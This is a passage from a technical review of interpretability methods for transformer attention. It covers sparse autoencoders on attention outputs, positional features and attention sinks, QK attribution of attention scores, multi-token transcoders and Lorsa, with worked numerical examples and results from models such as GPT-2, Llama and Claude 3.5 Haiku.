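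The dictionary could also cut the range into many narrow features, each active over a short stretch of positions. One direction isn't enough for that. A ReLU encoder can switch a feature on above some value of 1/n, but it can't switch the feature off again at a higher value. It can do so once position traces a curve. Say a second head's weight on the first token falls as 1/n², so that the two heads together give the point (1/n, 1/n²). The encoder

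f = ReLU(0.4/n − 1/n² − 0.03)

is then positive from the fourth token to the ninth and zero everywhere else.

Narrow features don't reduce the number of active features on a given token, since at least one of them has to be active there. But each is active on only a small share of all tokens, and together they can fit a curve that no single direction fits. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequently active features in Gemma Scope 2, which should favour narrow ones.

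Real heads seldom attend evenly. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give the general form. If the score depends only on distance, through some function f, the weight of token j at token i is

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i)),

counting positions from zero. The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every token. Equal scores give the 1/n case. If exp(f) instead halves with each step back, starting from 1, then Zᵢ runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. By the fifth token it is within about 3% of its limit, and a head like this carries almost no absolute position from then on.

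Ruscio and colleagues looked for the effect in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, which all use rotary embeddings. For each head, they fitted a model with one free parameter per distance, then measured how much more variance absolute position explained. In each model's most affected head, the gain was 5 percentage points for Llama, 11 for Qwen and 24 for Mistral. The effect was largest in the first five tokens of the text, about a quarter as large in the next seven, half that in the following thirteen, and small after that.

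When they removed the causal mask without retraining, the effect over the first five tokens fell by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. They attribute the rest to position-dependent content in the residual stream. This split is approximate, because removing the mask also changes the activations. They define the fit on scores before the softmax, but they probably measured it on the attention weights, because removing the mask halves the effect even in Mistral's first layer, where the mask can't influence those scores. Either way, the measurements concern attention patterns, and how much of the effect reaches z also depends on the values.

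### Positional features in trained dictionaries

The clearest example of narrow positional features comes from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before the first layer, where no attention has taken place. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an SAE trained on these activations. Each activation is a token embedding plus a position vector, so they could generate every possible input to the SAE by combining each token with each position.

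A feature's positional score was its highest average activation at any position, with each average taken over all tokens in the vocabulary. Only about 50 of the 24,576 features were positional, and they had almost no overlap with the features that respond to particular tokens. Before the ReLU, a positional feature's activation rose and fell along the text almost like a sine wave, but it rose above zero only once within the 128-token training length. The first few positions had features of their own, sometimes several each, while later positions shared a feature with their neighbours.

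The sharing adds little squared error because neighbouring positions, such as 90 and 91, have very similar vectors. A researcher who needs to tell those two positions apart may not be able to do so from the features.

In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, SAEs have learned frequently active features, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) identified some that track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Neither result is about attention outputs, but GPT-2's first attention layer reads the activation that Chughtai and Lau studied, so its z probably contains mixtures of the same position vectors. Position and content should be harder to separate in such a mixture than in the sum of one token vector and one position vector.

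### An order relation that looked like a position

The best evidence that attention outputs don't encode position mainly as smooth magnitudes comes from Kissane and colleagues' work on indirect object identification, a much-studied task. If they did, sparse features would be a poor tool for studying position. In this task, the model reads a sentence that repeats one of two names, such as "When John and Mary got to the shop, John handed the milk to", and has to continue with the other name, "Mary". Researchers score it by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

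Earlier work had shown that heads in the middle of GPT-2 Small write a "positional signal" at the second "John", and that later heads use it to avoid repeating that name. Nobody had established whether the signal was the index of the first "John", its distance from the second, or something else.

Kissane and colleagues deleted the features of their layer 5 SAE one at a time, and three of the deletions clearly reduced the logit difference. All three features were active on repeated tokens, but they differed in whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the signal is an order relation, not an index or a distance.

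They then tested the idea without the SAE. They took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name and replaced them with outputs from an altered prompt. One version of the altered prompt had different names, filler text at the start, and more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the absolute positions and the distance between the occurrences but preserved whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The other version changed only "and" to "alongside".

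| Altered prompt | What changes | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|---|
| New names, filler at the start, filler between occurrences | token identity, absolute position, distance | 93% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | the word that defines the order relation | 43% |

The percentages use deletion of both outputs as the 0% baseline. If the original logit difference were 3 and deletion reduced it to 1, 93% would mean a logit difference of 2.86 and 43% would mean 1.86.

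The 93% result is strong evidence that these outputs do not help with this task by encoding an index or a distance. The 43% result is also evidence against a vaguer signal, such as "second name in the sentence", because changing "and" should not have affected it. But 43% is still well above zero. The model may treat "alongside" partly as it treats "and", since both join two names, or the outputs may contain something else that helps.

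The experiment shows what the model used at one token, in two layers, on one kind of sentence. The same outputs could still contain absolute position that the task doesn't need. Both replacements used complete attention outputs, including whatever the SAE would have missed, so the result is stronger evidence about the outputs than about the dictionary. The dictionary contributed the hypothesis, which earlier work without SAEs had not reached. So at least some of what people call positional information is an order relation that sparse features capture well.

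### Reconstruction error by token position

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss against token position for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. They used sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens such as the start token. They describe the shapes of the curves without listing values:

| Site | First few tokens | Later tokens |
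|---|---|---|
| z | rises quickly from near zero | keeps rising, but essentially flat after token 100 |
| MLP output | rises quickly from near zero | peaks around token 10, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | rises quickly from near zero | keeps rising and levels off more gradually than z |

Other models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels gave similar curves. The increase in the model's prediction loss was too noisy to show a clear pattern, although it also seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens.

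Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, whereas MLP layers do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. The arithmetic of attention points the same way. At the first token after the start token, a head can only output

a × v_start + (1 − a) × v_current.

At the second token, the output depends only on the current token and one weight per head, because the start token's value is the same in every text. At the hundredth token, each head can mix a hundred values, so the dictionary has many more combinations to cover. Error may be low at early positions only because there is less to reconstruct, and the fraction of variance the dictionary leaves unexplained is not necessarily lower there.

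The flat stretch after token 100 is reassuring about text in general, but the dictionary could still be losing positional information there. In the 1/n example, the positional signal is so small by token 500 that a dictionary could drop it entirely after token 19 and add almost nothing to the error at token 500.

The curve also matters for circuit studies that use short prompts, such as the sentence about John and Mary, which has fewer than 20 words. If GPT-2 Small resembles the Gemma models in this respect, such prompts contain only the early positions, where reconstruction is easiest, and an SAE that performs well on them may do worse further into a long document.

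### Attention sinks

A head's weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In one layer of Qwen 2.5, Ruscio and colleagues found a head that gave its sink 99% of the weight on average. The sink held little information about the text. A classifier using the residual stream at the sink picked the text's topic correctly from four options 22% of the time, slightly below chance.

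Attention sinks mostly follow the start token rather than the first position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8, the head that attended to it most gave it 92% of the weight in Llama and 94% in Mistral. In Llama, though, position 0 still received 59% of the weight from the head that attended to it most. Qwen adds no start token, and its sink is whichever token comes first.

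A head that puts weight a on the start token adds a × v_start to its output. Because the start token attends only to itself, v_start is the same in every text, and only a varies. If a stays between 0.9 and 1 and averages 0.95, the dictionary's constant offset b can absorb 0.95 × v_start, leaving at most 0.05 × v_start to reconstruct. If a is 0.9 on half of all tokens and 0.1 on the other half, the best constant leaves an error of 0.4 × v_start on every token. Removing that error requires a feature that is active on half of all tokens.

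Ruscio and colleagues compared each head's output, measured after the output matrix, at the same position across different texts, and their results fit this account. In Llama, the 10% of heads that attended most to the sink had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between texts, against 0.14 for the 10% that attended least. The figures for Mistral were 0.49 and 0.06. In Qwen, the heads that attended most to the sink were no more consistent than the others (0.40 against 0.49), because the first token differs from text to text. In two of Qwen's heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction.

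A constant offset can't absorb a contribution that depends on the first token. A dictionary for a model like Qwen would need features for the different first tokens, many of which rarely appear in that position, or it would leave part of the sink's contribution in the reconstruction error. No one seems to have measured how large this part is.

Reconstruction errors at the sink token itself can also do damage. For the residual stream, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that first positions are extremely easy to reconstruct by normalised squared error, but that inserting the reconstruction there harms the model's predictions more than inserting it elsewhere. Activations at the first position are typically more than ten times as long as others. If an activation has length 3,000 and the reconstruction misses just 0.1% of its squared length, the error has length of about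 95, close to that of an ordinary activation with length 100.

This shouldn't carry over directly to attention outputs. The layer normalises the residual stream before computing values, which removes the extra length. At the start token each head has only one token to attend to, so z is that token's value, which is the same in every text. An SAE could learn this vector easily, but Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues both left the start token out of their training data. Their SAEs weren't trained to reconstruct it and may do so poorly, and their published averages don't include it. Anyone who traces a circuit through the start token should check the error there separately.

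### Contexts longer than the training length

Researchers usually train SAEs on short texts, while the models accept much longer ones. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for a Gemma Scope SAE trained on z, and He and colleagues truncated their training documents to the same length.

Learned position embeddings can make an SAE fail badly beyond its training context length. The SAE that Chughtai and Lau studied was trained only on the first 128 positions. At later positions, its reconstruction error was considerably worse than that of a random vector with a similar norm. Features for early positions became active again, and features for particular tokens activated on the wrong ones. For example, a feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" also became active on the token "leep". The later position vectors overlapped with directions that the encoder used for other purposes.

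The same failure is likely for z in GPT-2's early layers, where the values contain position vectors. Rotary models have no new vectors beyond the training length, and Chughtai and Lau mention that SAEs for the rotary model Pythia don't seem to have the problem. The 1/n signal also causes little error in longer contexts. It is about 0.001 at token 1,024 and 0.0001 at token 8,192, so a dictionary that treats both as zero adds almost no squared error.

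Llama Scope (He et al.) measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses rotary position embeddings. The test used 166 documents from a long-text benchmark, each truncated to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The error had levelled off by then. Some of the increase may come from the type of text, since the benchmark's documents differ from the training data. A larger limitation is that the paper does not state which of its SAEs were tested. They cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the z curve in Gemma Scope gives no reason to expect the same 12% increase at each site.

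More recent work reaches greater lengths but measures other things:

- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs applied to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. These SAEs encode the average activation over a whole passage. They picked out a document's main themes more reliably than an ordinary SAE, but the evidence is a set of examples, with no reconstruction errors. The Transformer Circuits Thread gives the site as the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.
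- *S3-Attention* (2026) trains TopK SAEs on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and uses them to retrieve relevant passages from long inputs. The average input ranges from about 3,600 to 18,400 tokens, depending on the task. The results are scores for question answering and summarisation, which can stay high even if the SAEs reconstruct poorly.

McDougall and colleagues report their metrics for Gemma Scope 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measures how well an attention-output dictionary reconstructs outputs in contexts longer than those it was trained on, and no other study from those years seems to either.

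The missing test would take little work, because the SAEs for z are public. A researcher could place the same passage after 500 tokens of unrelated text and again after 20,000, then compare the FVU of z on that passage. This would separate the effect of length from the effect of the text, so any increase would have to come from what the heads do with the extra context. A second comparison, using earlier text that the passage refers back to, would test whether the dictionary reconstructs z well when long-range attention is useful for predicting the passage.

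## Which tokens a head attended to, and why

In the toy layer from the first section, two different attention patterns gave the same z. The same can happen when values are vectors. Suppose three tokens have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A head that divides its attention equally between the first two tokens outputs

½ × (2, 0) + ½ × (0, 2) = (1, 1),

and a head that gives all its attention to the third token outputs (1, 1) as well. The reconstruction error can be zero in both cases, so neither FVU nor loss recovered registers that the pattern is missing.

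The difference has no effect on the rest of the model, but it matters when explaining where the vector came from. With the patterns held fixed, changing the third token's value would change the output completely in one case and not at all in the other.

### When an output leaves the pattern open

In the example, one value is exactly the average of the other two, which would be an unlikely coincidence for three values in a real model, where the vectors are much longer. But *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that some ambiguity is unavoidable once the text is long enough.

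The proof counts unknowns and equations. A head that can attend to n tokens has n attention weights. Matching a given output takes one equation for each of the d_v numbers in a value vector, and one more equation makes the weights sum to one. When n is larger than d_v + 1, the weights can change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax makes every weight positive to begin with, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive.

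Each value vector in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers, so from the 66th token on, different attention weights can give the same output. At the 1,000th token, there are at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. How far they can move in those directions depends on the attention pattern. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the other weights are close to zero and can't decrease much, so a focused pattern is usually less ambiguous than a diffuse one.

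Brunner and colleagues measured the effect in BERT, an older model whose tokens also attend to later tokens. They subtracted the part of each attention pattern that has no influence on the output and called the rest effective attention. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but for longer texts, up to 128 tokens, the correlation between them fell as length grew. BERT's middle layers seem to attend heavily to a separator token, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention. Effective weights can be negative, so they are awkward to read as attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection whose results are still probability distributions.

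*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that this analysis ignores how a head computes its weights, and that the size of the key vectors matters too. Once the keys are given, all n scores depend on the d_k numbers in the query, so the head can produce at most a d_k-dimensional family of patterns, however long the text is. In most models d_k is no larger than d_v, so counting equations no longer guarantees that the head could have produced a second pattern with the same output. But using this constraint requires knowing every key and value in the text, and a dictionary trained on z has no access to them.

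### Attribution with the recorded pattern

The simplest remedy is to record the pattern while the model runs. Kissane and colleagues combine the recorded pattern with the SAE's encoder in a method called direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the encoder's offset, a feature's activation is the dot product of z with that feature's encoder weights w. Since z is a weighted sum of values, the activation splits into one contribution for each head h and source token j:

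w · z = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ (wₕ · vₕⱼ),

where wₕ is the part of w that applies to head h.

For the three tokens above, let w = (1, 1). If the attention pattern is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the tokens contribute 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2; if it is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, they contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8. The output is (1, 1) and the activation is 2 in both cases. The attributions differ because they are computed from the attention pattern, which does not come from the dictionary.

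In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on each head's slice of z in GPT-2 Small. One first-layer feature is active on "then". Direct feature attribution shows that the head drew on an earlier "If", which the activation alone doesn't show.

Kissane and colleagues also apply the method recursively. If a researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation steps, the values depend linearly on the features of earlier attention layers, so the researcher can trace a contribution back layer by layer. The recursion works only from attention layer to attention layer, because MLP layers aren't linear.

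Freezing the attention pattern makes the method simple but prevents it from explaining the pattern. A token's contribution to a feature is large when the head gave the token a lot of weight and the token's value vector aligned with the feature. The formula doesn't include the queries and keys that produced the weight.

The attended token can also be a misleading clue to why a head attended to it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining attention heads across many texts and applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia-related features there. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a"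 fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Attribution by source token would point to "a", which means nothing here on its own. Even the recursive version would miss the effect that the Zambia-related features had through the key, because a calculation with frozen attention patterns counts only what passes through the values.

### Expanding a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the scores themselves. Leaving out the scaling and any normalisation, the score between a query token and a key token is

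s = x_q W_QK x_kᵀ, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs trained on the residual stream to write each side as features, an offset and an error:

x_q = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε_q, x_k = Σ gⱼdⱼ + b + ε_k.

Multiplying this out gives

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢ W_QK dⱼᵀ) + terms that contain an offset or an error.

Each product in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, and all the terms add up to the score. This expansion is called QK attribution. For example, a query feature of strength 2, a key feature of strength 3 and an interaction of 0.5 contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the query-side offset interacts with the same key feature at 0.2, it adds another 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, whatever features are active at the query token. If the full score is 4 and no other features or offsets contribute, the error terms account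 for the remaining 0.4.

The errors here come from dictionaries for the residual stream, not for attention outputs, and they affect both the query and the key. If the features and offset made up 80% of each vector, and the error were the missing 20% in the same direction, the terms without an error would make up only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. Real errors also point in other directions, so the share can be higher or lower.

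A model has many heads, so the researchers also need to know which scores are worth explaining. They start from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on one prompt. For each connection between features in adjacent layers, they calculate how much each head carries:

source activation × target activation × (how strongly the head's OV circuit maps one feature to the other) × attention weight.

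Kamath and colleagues call these numbers head loadings. Calculating them requires features at every layer, because the number of possible paths between two features multiplies with each layer that separates them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, influence between features five layers apart could pass through any one head or skip attention at each layer, giving 13⁵ = 371,293 paths. The team chose SAEs on the residual stream because, with the alternatives, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

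### Three prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph for this prompt had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The graph showed that the model attended to the name and copied it, but not why it attended to that word instead of another.

QK attribution showed that the heads carrying this connection had two preferences, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. The necessary information was already on "Sally" because heads in an earlier step had attended from first names to the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and carried over the fact that the previous word was "Aunt".

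As a test, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

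With a longer name, a head can attend to a token for several reasons at once. When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions also interact with each other. Pairs that mix these two groups of features contribute little, so the attention score behaves like a sum of two independent matches.

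The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model answers "B". Again, the earlier graph showed only that the model had copied "B". In the QK attributions, a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with both the constant offset on the query side and a query-side feature for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer. So these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

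To test this, the team suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could not trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The attribution explains why the heads attended to one option, but the feature it relies on originates partly in the reconstruction error.

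The third prompt asks whether the color of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's color first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both versions, features on "banana" fed into the answer, and the small differences between those features didn't explain the different results. The heads that carried the features differed between the two versions.

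One group of heads, which the team calls concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and wrote a feature for plausible properties. When they didn't match, the discordance heads attended to "banana" instead and wrote a feature for discordant statements. In the "yellow" prompt, the team weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

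Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer, though flipping "No" to "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse. The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers at intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for "5", and again there was no clear evidence that the model first computed the answer.

A dictionary for the attention output could represent the result of the banana comparison, since the heads write that result as a direction. But the comparison itself, a match between a color and a fruit, happened in the attention scores, so the dictionary could not show it.

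### Competition between tokens

A token's attention weight depends on every other token's score as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. If one token has a score of 5 and the only other token has 0, the first gets 99% of the weight. If the other token has 7 instead, the first gets 12%, although its score and every term in its QK attribution are unchanged.

Adding the same amount to every key's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the interaction between a query feature and the key-side offset adds the same amount to every score, because the offset is the same at every key. This interaction can make up a large share of a score without affecting which tokens the head attends to.

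Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, at all the competing tokens, but have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects. Luger and colleagues have the same difficulty. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B" just by giving A's keys higher scores. Examining one query token and one key token at a time would miss this rule.

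Friedman and colleagues provide direct evidence that such competition affects output features. They describe a feature that responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://", which weakens the feature. They call this an absence rule because the feature partly encodes that "twitter" is missing. Texts that strongly activate the feature will seldom contain the word, so neither a list of those texts nor their direct feature attributions would reveal the rule.

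To find absence rules, the researchers looked for a distractor, which is an input feature that attracts a higher attention score than the usual source and whose value lowers the output feature. Direct feature attribution would capture the effect of the distractor's value but not the attention weight it takes from the usual source. For first-layer features, putting a distracting word at the start of a text reduced the activation, and more copies reduced it further. The paper gives different figures for the share of features with a distractor: over a quarter, over a third and a majority. The effect is less frequent in ordinary text, where only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a feature's usual pattern also contained its distractor.

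### Position and the limits of single examples

Basic QK attribution uses the same matrix, W_QK, for every pair of tokens. With rotary embeddings, the matrix depends on the distance between the tokens, so the same two features can contribute differently when they are 5 tokens apart than when they are 500 apart. Kamath and colleagues think the method extends to such models, but positional information would still affect the scores without appearing as a feature of the residual stream. Their account of Aunt Sally ignores position. If a text named several aunts, the head should attend most to the most recent one, and features for names alone would not explain how it does so.

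Content and position can also have opposite effects on an attention score. Friedman and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an "If" and a "then" that match in content but are so far apart that positional features lower their score. Whether the head attends depends on the net effect, which no single pair of features describes.

Attributions for individual examples may also suggest the wrong general rule. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second part to the first. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for three-digit numbers, which seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in turn in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that nothing in the attributions had suggested.

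### Explaining scores without a dictionary

Two methods from 2026 work directly with queries and keys, so they avoid the reconstruction error of the residual-stream SAEs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a researcher names in advance, such as "the listed item belongs to the requested category". They collect pairs of queries and keys that match on this property and pairs that don't, and hold other properties constant as far as possible. They then compute

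ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match],

where q and k are column vectors. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple products of two directions, identifies the directions in query space and key space that respond to the property.

In an artificial task with two known properties, the method found the correct number of dimensions for each as long as both fitted into the head together. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers studied heads that attend to the items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single direction. Swapping the components in these five directions between the keys of a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other much more effectively than swapping those in five random directions. The swap did not move all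 the attention, so the keys must contain something else that these heads use.

Lee and colleagues found a similar shortfall in prompts that place items in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. Order of mention took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item nine or ten. Swapping both sets of components moved most of the attention, but not all. They also divided each score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The remainder measures how much of the score order and identity don't explain, but it doesn't show which properties are missing.

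Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, need no list of properties. They decompose W_QK itself, which turns the score into

s = Σₘ σₘ (x_q · uₘ)(x_k · vₘ).

The sum has at most as many terms as the head has dimensions, and it has no error term. The directions uₘ and vₘ are useful if they coincide with meaningful features. Franco and colleagues proved that they do in a simplified model where a head has to respond to one pair of features and the features are spread evenly through the space. The same was true in small trained models, even when a head had to respond to 20 pairs.

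Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia, so alignment was tested indirectly in these models. If it holds, a few terms should supply most of a score. Both models showed evidence of this sparsity, but it doesn't prove that each direction is a feature.

### Multi-token transcoders

All these methods study content and movement separately and then try to join them. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a model that learns both at once, the multi-token transcoder. They present the work as preliminary, closer to a report at a lab meeting than to a finished paper. The transcoder receives the residual stream of a whole text at the input of a layer and predicts the layer's attention output in three steps:

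1. An encoder computes feature activations at every source token, as an SAE would.
2. Each feature has a fixed list of weights, one per original head. The transcoder multiplies the heads' recorded patterns by these weights and adds them up, which gives the feature a pattern of its own. It uses this pattern to move the activations to later tokens.
3. At each destination, a decoder multiplies the activations that arrive by the features' output directions and adds them up.

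If cₕ is the feature's weight for head h and fⱼ its activation at source token j, the activation that arrives at token t is

g_t = Σⱼ Σₕ cₕ aₕ(t, j) fⱼ.

Say a feature has strength 3 at one earlier token and zero elsewhere. At the destination, one head gives that token an attention weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. If the feature's own attention pattern weights each head's pattern by 0.5, it gives the token a weight of 0.6, so the feature arrives with strength 1.8.

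A researcher can therefore inspect both the source and destination tokens of a feature, while an attention-output SAE has activations only at the destination. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features, many of which had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the patterns come from the original heads, so the transcoders can't explain why those heads attended where they did.

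### Lorsa's heads and their patterns

Lorsa, the replacement layer that He and colleagues introduced, computes its own patterns instead of borrowing them. It works in five steps:

1. Each Lorsa head computes queries, keys and a pattern in the usual way.
2. From each source token it reads a single number, vⱼ, by taking the dot product of the residual stream with one direction.
3. It adds these numbers up according to its pattern, so its activation at token t is z_t = Σⱼ a(t, j) vⱼ.
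4. At each token, the layer keeps only the heads with the largest activations.
5. Each of these heads multiplies its activation by its own output direction, and the layer adds up the results.

For a layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 original heads, Lorsa uses about 6,000 heads, with 64 active per token. Groups of 64 Lorsa heads share query and key weights, so there are only 96 different attention patterns. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa uses about 32,000 heads, with 128 active per token and 256 different patterns.

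The terms a(t, j)vⱼ show which tokens a head drew on. Direct feature attribution does the same for an SAE feature, but it leaves a dozen or more patterns to examine instead of one. In Llama, six Lorsa heads retrieve the operands of "36 + 62 =". Three of them respond to the first operand: one if it lies between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds what He and colleagues call subtoken induction heads, which complete repeated sequences at the level of characters.

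Since Lorsa has its own queries and keys, a researcher can also study why a head attends to a token. One Pythia head predicts "you" when the current word preceded "you" earlier in the text. Its attention pattern depends mainly on query features for the current word, such as "thank" or "with", and key features for a "you" that followed the same word.

This explains Lorsa's attention pattern, which may differ from the original model's. Training compares only the outputs, and outputs don't determine patterns, so even a Lorsa layer with no error could attend to different tokens. The comparison of initialisations mentioned earlier suggests that the patterns do differ. Lorsa's error was highest when He and colleagues fixed its query and key weights to those of the original heads, and lowest when the weights started at those values but could change. Changing them may separate operations that the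 original heads mix together, or it may just fit the outputs better by computing them differently from the original model.

Luger and colleagues compare the ways in which attention-output SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa handle patterns:

| Method | Pattern | What a researcher can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | not part of the model | source tokens, after supplying the recorded pattern |
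| Multi-token transcoder | a mixture of the original heads' patterns | source tokens of each feature |
| Lorsa | computed from its own queries and keys | source tokens, and why Lorsa attends to them |

All three give each feature a single output direction, so an operation that moves many kinds of information, such as copying, has to be split among many features. Lorsa's scores also remain hard to interpret, because reducing the dimension of its queries and keys below that of the original heads made its predictions much worse.

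### Features spread over several heads

Transcoder features can draw on any mixture of heads. To test whether they need to, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version that restricts each feature to one head. At equal squared error, this version usually had two to four times as many active features (L0). Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

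This result would be expected if the original model spread single features over several heads, since the restricted version would then need several entries to imitate one. But a feature that can mix patterns is also more flexible, which should improve the fit somewhat even if every real feature belonged to one head. Jermyn and colleagues treat the result as moderate evidence for spreading.

The spread may also extend across layers. A single SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half the total L0 of two separate SAEs at equal error.

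Lorsa provides a more direct count. For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues calculated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of its output. One was enough for about half of the Lorsa heads. About a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and another eighth needed more than three. (The main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%, but the breakdown in the appendix implies about 50%.) These counts describe Lorsa's decomposition, and another decomposition of the same layer could give different ones.

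Luger and colleagues suspect that some features are spread over several heads, but the evidence so far is statistical. They know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that is unclear in each head alone but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

The evidence is stronger for the reverse case, where one head does several jobs. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed one case without the SAE. Deleting one particular head in layer 10 did more damage to both copying digits and completing web addresses than deleting any other head in that layer. The Haiku head that joins the parts of a year also joins the parts of long words and attends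 from one line break to another.

These two findings are independent. If an MLP neuron has several meanings, other neurons are necessary to distinguish them, because the neuron writes in only one direction. An attention head can write in many directions, so later layers can distinguish its functions without a second head.

### Whether content and movement go together

An SAE learns features from the contents of a vector, without any information about where those features will go. This would be harmless if where a model moves information were unrelated to what it moves, because researchers could then take SAE features and work out separately which heads move them. Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons to test whether the two are related.

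In the first, they passed each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in the given text. Transcoder features looked slightly cleaner on the same texts. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because SAE features could use only one head at a time but could switch heads from text to text, which transcoder features can't do.

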